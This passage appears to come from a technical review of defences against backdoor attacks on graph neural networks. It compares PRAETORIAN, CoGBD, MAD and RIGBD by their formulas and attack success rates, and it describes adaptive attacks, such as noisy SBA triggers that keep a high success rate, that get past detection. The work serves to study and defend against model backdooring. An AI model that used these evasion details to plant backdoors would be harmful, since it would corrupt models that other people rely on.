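PRAETORIAN flags nodes that are unusually easy to reconstruct from their neighbours, as trigger nodes with a repeated pattern tend to be. A reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.5 scores 8, and one with a similarity of 0.9 scores 1,000. The outlier filter that DPGBA evaded does the opposite and flags nodes that are hard to reconstruct.

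The external score measures how much the neighbours' predictions change when the defender hides a node's features. Let $p_j$ be the class probabilities of neighbour $j$ before the change and $\bar p_j$ those after it. Then

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_j,\bar p_j)+\mathrm{JS}(p_j,\bar p_j)\big]$$

KL is the divergence that RIGBD uses to measure prediction variance under edge dropping, and JS is a symmetric version with an upper limit.

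PRAETORIAN weights each of the two scores by the number of hosts times the number of trigger nodes it finds using that score alone, then adds the weighted scores. If it finds nine hosts and 20 trigger nodes using one score, that score gets a weight of 180, and if it finds nothing, the score gets a weight of zero.

PRAETORIAN then turns the scores into a list of hosts. It raises the scores to a power, which exaggerates the high ones, and passes them along edges so that hosts pick up the scores of their triggers. It ranks the labelled nodes by score and cuts the list at the largest gap within the top 10%. If the scores begin 9.0, 8.7, 8.5, 8.2, 8.0, 2.1 and 1.9, the cut comes after the fifth node. A label counts as a possible target only if at least five nodes above the cut have it. If just one label qualifies, PRAETORIAN goes down the ranking and collects nodes with that label until three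 nodes in a row have other labels. It then flags high-scoring nodes near the hosts as triggers.

For retraining, PRAETORIAN removes the flagged nodes from the training graph and trains normally on the rest. At the same time, it trains the model on the full poisoned graph to reject the target label for flagged hosts and triggers. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}} \ell\big(f(v_i),y_i\big) \;-\; \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{flagged}} \ell\big(f(v_i),y_t\big)$$

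where $\ell$ is cross-entropy.

Yang and colleagues tested PRAETORIAN against nine attacks. They ran four existing attacks (SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA) on all four of their datasets and five adaptive attacks mostly on Cora. For the existing attacks, PRAETORIAN reduced the average ASR from 85.0% to 0.55%. Clean accuracy was 0.6 points lower on average than for a model trained on an unpoisoned graph. PRAETORIAN found 95% of hosts and 91% of trigger nodes, and nearly 99% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned. On unpoisoned graphs, it flagged about three nodes or fewer on average.

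The ASRs on OGB-arxiv show why PRAETORIAN needs both scores.

| Attack | No defence | Internal score only | External score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 47.3% | 0.03% | 48.6% | 0.03% |
| GTA | 93.7% | 96.0% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| UGBA | 99.0% | 0.16% | 99.1% | 0.05% |
| DPGBA | 92.3% | 0.02% | 92.7% | 0.00% |

DPGBA links its three trigger nodes to one another, so when the defender hides one, the other two keep the attack working. The external score therefore barely changes, but the pattern the nodes share gives a high internal score. GTA often leaves only one trigger node attached to the host. That node has no other trigger nodes to correlate with, but hiding it changes the host's prediction.

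The same paper has the clearest comparison so far between deleting poisoned nodes and training against them. Yang and colleagues kept the list of flagged nodes fixed and changed only how they handled those nodes. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) averaged over attacks.

| Repair | Cora | PubMed | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete flagged nodes and retrain | 62.4% | 70.4% | 65.5% |
| Also train against flagged hosts | 4.7% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
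| Also train against flagged triggers | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

On OGB-arxiv, the hosts that PRAETORIAN missed could have planted the backdoor again. Missing a tenth of the 565 hosts leaves more than 50 in the training data. On Cora, missed hosts are a less likely explanation because PRAETORIAN found every host and trigger node for UGBA and DPGBA in the main experiments. Yet the average of 62.4% implies ASRs of around 50% or more for those two attacks, even if GTA reached 100% and SBA matched its ASR without a defence, so many of these triggers probably fool a model without a backdoor.

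### The attacker's claimed dilemma

Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker who weakens both traces must accept either a low ASR or a conspicuous change to the graph. Their theorem splits the trigger's effect in two. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the change in the host's class scores when only the trigger nodes in $S$ are present, and let $T$ be the whole trigger. Then

$$\Delta(T) = \underbrace{\sum_{t\in T}\Delta(\{t\})}_{\text{external influence}} + \underbrace{\Delta(T)-\sum_{t\in T}\Delta(\{t\})}_{\text{internal correlation}}$$

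If three nodes each raise the target label's score by 0.2 alone and by 3 together, external influence accounts for 0.6 of the increase and internal correlation for the other 2.4. By the theorem, if the total effect has size at least $\Theta$, one of the two parts has size at least $\Theta/2$.

This is true of any quantity split into two parts, so the theorem does not show that the defender can detect either one. A host already close to being classified as the target class may need only a small push, and clean neighbours also influence predictions. The defender can't compute the two parts without knowing the trigger, and the scores only approximate them. In tests on Cora and PubMed, the rank correlation with the exact quantities was 0.66 for the external score and 0.61 for the internal one. The case for the dilemma therefore depends mostly on the adaptive attacks.

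One attack uses a single trigger node, which removes any correlation between trigger nodes, and attaches it only to hosts already in the target class, which reduces its visible influence. On Cora with ten hosts, this version of DPGBA had an attack success rate (ASR) of 53.7% without a defence, compared with 94.4% for the ordinary attack. PRAETORIAN found only 28% of the hosts but still reduced the ASR to 18.1%. Poisoning 40 hosts made the attack easier to detect, and the ASR after the defence was 0.4%. These results fit the claimed dilemma between evading detection and keeping the attack effective.

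The remaining 18.1% might not indicate a surviving backdoor, since it is not far above random guessing among Cora's seven classes. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* also found that DPGBA's ordinary triggers can make even an unpoisoned model misclassify nodes. Yang and colleagues do not report an unpoisoned baseline for the one-node version.

The same restrictions hardly weakened UGBA, which had an ASR of 92.2% without a defence. PRAETORIAN still found 84% of UGBA's hosts and reduced the ASR to 6.8%.

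Another adaptive attack did evade the defence, by adding noise to SBA's trigger features, with a standard deviation 30 times that of the original features, and using more trigger nodes and hosts. On Cora, some versions kept an ASR above 80% after the defence, and some high-ASR versions reduced clean accuracy only slightly. However, the attack changes the graph conspicuously. The largest setting attaches 100 nodes to each of 160 hosts, which adds 16,000 nodes to a network of 2,708. A simple outlier filter or a check on node degrees should detect this, but PRAETORIAN includes neither. In this case, the dilemma holds only if the defender also looks for rare features or structure.

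The most informed attacker had a full copy of PRAETORIAN and chose triggers by repeatedly running its detection and repair steps. The attack success rate was 98.1% without a defence and 0% with PRAETORIAN. Initial detection missed two of the three nodes in each trigger, but PRAETORIAN found them through the third. Clean accuracy was only 71.6% before the defence and fell to 68.1% after it.

When the attacker weakened the triggers in the training graph, PRAETORIAN still reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in all five settings. With several target labels in one graph, the ASR was 0% for DPGBA and 2.2% for UGBA.

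Yang and colleagues did not test a feature-only attack. PRAETORIAN could perform poorly against one, because the external score measures a node's effect on its neighbours, while a feature-only trigger acts mainly on the node that carries it.

### Nodes that differ from their neighbours

Pan, Chen and colleagues designed CoGBD to cover both subgraph and feature-only triggers. They define a node's feature-based homophily as the similarity between its features and the combined features of its neighbours:

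$$\mathcal{H}(v) = \mathrm{sim}\big(x_v,\ \mathrm{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\big)$$

AGGR can be an average and sim can be cosine similarity. Lin and colleagues had already used low similarity between linked nodes to isolate poisoned graphs. Pan, Chen and colleagues apply this test to individual nodes, and look for hosts (the nodes that triggers are attached to) as well as triggers. On OGB-arxiv, clean nodes had an average homophily of 0.83, compared with 0.58 for hosts under the GTA attack, 0.71 under UGBA and 0.53 under DPGBA.

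CoGBD doesn't flag nodes by homophily directly. It trains a network to reconstruct each node's features $x_i$ and the combined features of its neighbours $m_i$, and calls the reconstructions $\hat x_i$ and $\hat m_i$. The error for node $i$ is

$$e_i = \lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert m_i-\hat m_i\rVert^2 + \beta\lVert x_i-\hat m_i\rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. The last part is large when a node's features differ from what the network expects of its neighbourhood. By default, CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It cuts every edge of the flagged nodes that have no label, which it treats as triggers, and treats the labelled ones as hosts.

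Most flagged nodes can be clean. OGB-arxiv's training graph has about 135,000 nodes, so CoGBD flags about 4,000, but a feature-only attack with 565 hosts adds no trigger nodes. At least six in seven flagged nodes would then be clean. CoGBD limits the damage by giving each node a suspicion score between 0 and 1:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(e_i-\mu_e)/(\tau\sigma_e)\big)}$$

Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the score rises. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would give the most suspicious nodes the lowest scores, contrary to the paper's description.) With labelled nodes $V_L$ and suspected hosts $V_S$, the training loss is

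$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i\in V_L}(1-s_i)^a\,\ell\big(f(v_i),y_i\big) - \lambda\sum_{i\in V_S}s_i^b\,\ell\big(f(v_i),y_i\big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fixed exponents. A suspicious node therefore contributes less to ordinary training and more to training against its label. Without these weights, clean accuracy on OGB-arxiv was 1.8 to 4.6 points lower.

The table gives ASRs for SPEAR, which changes about 2% of a host's features, or at least five, and leaves every edge in place.

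| Defence | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 92.8% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Pruning dissimilar edges | 99.6% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| Outlier removal | 99.4% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 72.6% |
| RIGBD | 62.3% | 90.0% | 100% | 96.6% |
| CoGBD | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Pruning failed against SPEAR on OGB-arxiv, even though the trigger's host nodes there look very different from their neighbours. Cutting the edges between them leaves the trigger in the host's own features and removes neighbours that support the correct label. CoGBD uses a similar signal but trains the model to resist the trigger.

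CoGBD kept the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA at or below 2.9% on the four datasets. Clean accuracy was at most one point below the undefended model's and sometimes up to 2.3 points above it. On unpoisoned graphs, CoGBD lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Removing any one of the error's three parts raised UGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv to between 43% and 56%.

CoGBD doesn't always need to find the hosts to stop an attack. When it flagged only 1% of nodes on OGB-arxiv, it found all of UGBA's trigger nodes but none of its hosts, and cutting off the triggers was enough to reduce the attack success rate to 0%. With DPGBA, it found 18% of the trigger nodes and 53% of the hosts. The attack success rate was again 0%, and training against half of the hosts seems to have made up for the missed triggers.

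Some of the supporting results are weaker. With a graph attention network on Flickr, CoGBD had an ASR of 0% and the same accuracy, 40.35%, against all four attacks, possibly because the model gave every node the same label. On Cora, the reported detection rates for UGBA imply that CoGBD flagged about 117 poisoned nodes, but 3% of the graph is at most 85 nodes. These results must have used a larger share of the graph or fewer poisoned nodes than the paper states.

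### Graphs whose neighbours naturally differ

Pan, Chen and colleagues state a theorem that hosts have lower average homophily than clean nodes under any effective backdoor attack. Their proof assumes much more than that the attack is effective.

The proof first assumes that the average for clean nodes is at least the average for the whole graph. If the graph consists of clean and backdoored nodes, this means that backdoored nodes can't have a higher average than clean ones, which is nearly the conclusion. For subgraph attacks, the proof also directly assumes that the trigger lowers the similarity between a host and its neighbourhood.

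For feature-only attacks, the proof assumes that moving a node's features towards the target class moves them away from its neighbours' features. This is plausible when linked nodes usually share a class and the host is not in the target class, but it can fail when linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. Suppose a host has features (1, 0), and its neighbours' average features and the target class's typical features are both (0, 1). The proof measures similarity by inner product, so the host's homophily is 0. If the attacker changes the host's features to (1, 1), its homophily rises to 1, which means the trigger has made the host more similar to its neighbours.

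The assumption can also fail for a clean-label attack on an ordinary citation network, because the host's neighbours often belong to the target class too, as Xia and colleagues suggested for their attack, CGBA.

The experiments cover Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, none of which was chosen because its neighbouring nodes differ. The Flickr results are indirect evidence that CoGBD can work without a large gap in homophily. SPEAR's host nodes there resembled their neighbours almost as much as clean nodes did, yet CoGBD found every one. Its reconstruction error must therefore detect something that average cosine similarity does not, so the theorem doesn't explain this result.

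### Comparing the defences

MAD, PRAETORIAN and CoGBD were all tested against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on the same four datasets. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after each defence.

| Dataset | Attack | MAD | PRAETORIAN | CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GTA | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Cora | UGBA | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Cora | DPGBA | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| PubMed | GTA | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
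| PubMed | UGBA | 0.8% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| PubMed | DPGBA | 0.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Flickr | All three | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | GTA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | UGBA | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| OGB-arxiv | DPGBA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These differences are too small to rank the defences, and the experiments differ in ways that could matter more. On Cora, the attacker poisoned 10 nodes in the MAD and PRAETORIAN experiments but 40 in the CoGBD ones. On OGB-arxiv, the attacker poisoned 160 nodes in the MAD experiments and 565 in the other two. MAD's results are averages over three types of GNN, while the other two columns are for a GCN. None of the three papers tests either of the other two defences.

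RIGBD appears in all three papers, and its results vary far more than those in the table above.

| Source of RIGBD's ASR | UGBA, Cora | DPGBA, Cora | UGBA, OGB-arxiv | DPGBA, OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGBD paper | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| MAD paper | 7.2% | 12.3% | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| PRAETORIAN paper | 92.5% | 75.5% | 0.0% | 61.5% |
| CoGBD paper | 13.2% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 0.02% |

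Yang and colleagues traced part of the variation to the attack's settings. When they reduced UGBA's hosts from 40 to 10 and lowered its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, the attack success rate against RIGBD rose from 0.4% to 92.4%. In their experiments, DPGBA also attached its trigger to each OGB-arxiv host by three edges. If RIGBD randomly drops half of the edges, only one copy of the graph in eight loses all three, which makes hosts harder to find.

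The effectiveness of other baselines depends on when the defender uses them. When Yang and colleagues applied outlier removal only during training, GTA still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.5% on Cora. In the MAD paper, outlier removal reduced GTA's ASR to 0.04%.

The papers also leave different attacks untested. LoSplit and CoGBD were tested against SPEAR, but MAD and PRAETORIAN were not. MAD and PRAETORIAN were tested against clean-label attacks that attach trigger nodes, while CoGBD was not tested against any clean-label attack. None of the three defences in the table was tested against an attack such as CGBA, which hides its trigger in existing features and keeps the correct labels. Yang and colleagues say they found no public code for existing clean-label attacks and built their own from UGBA and DPGBA.
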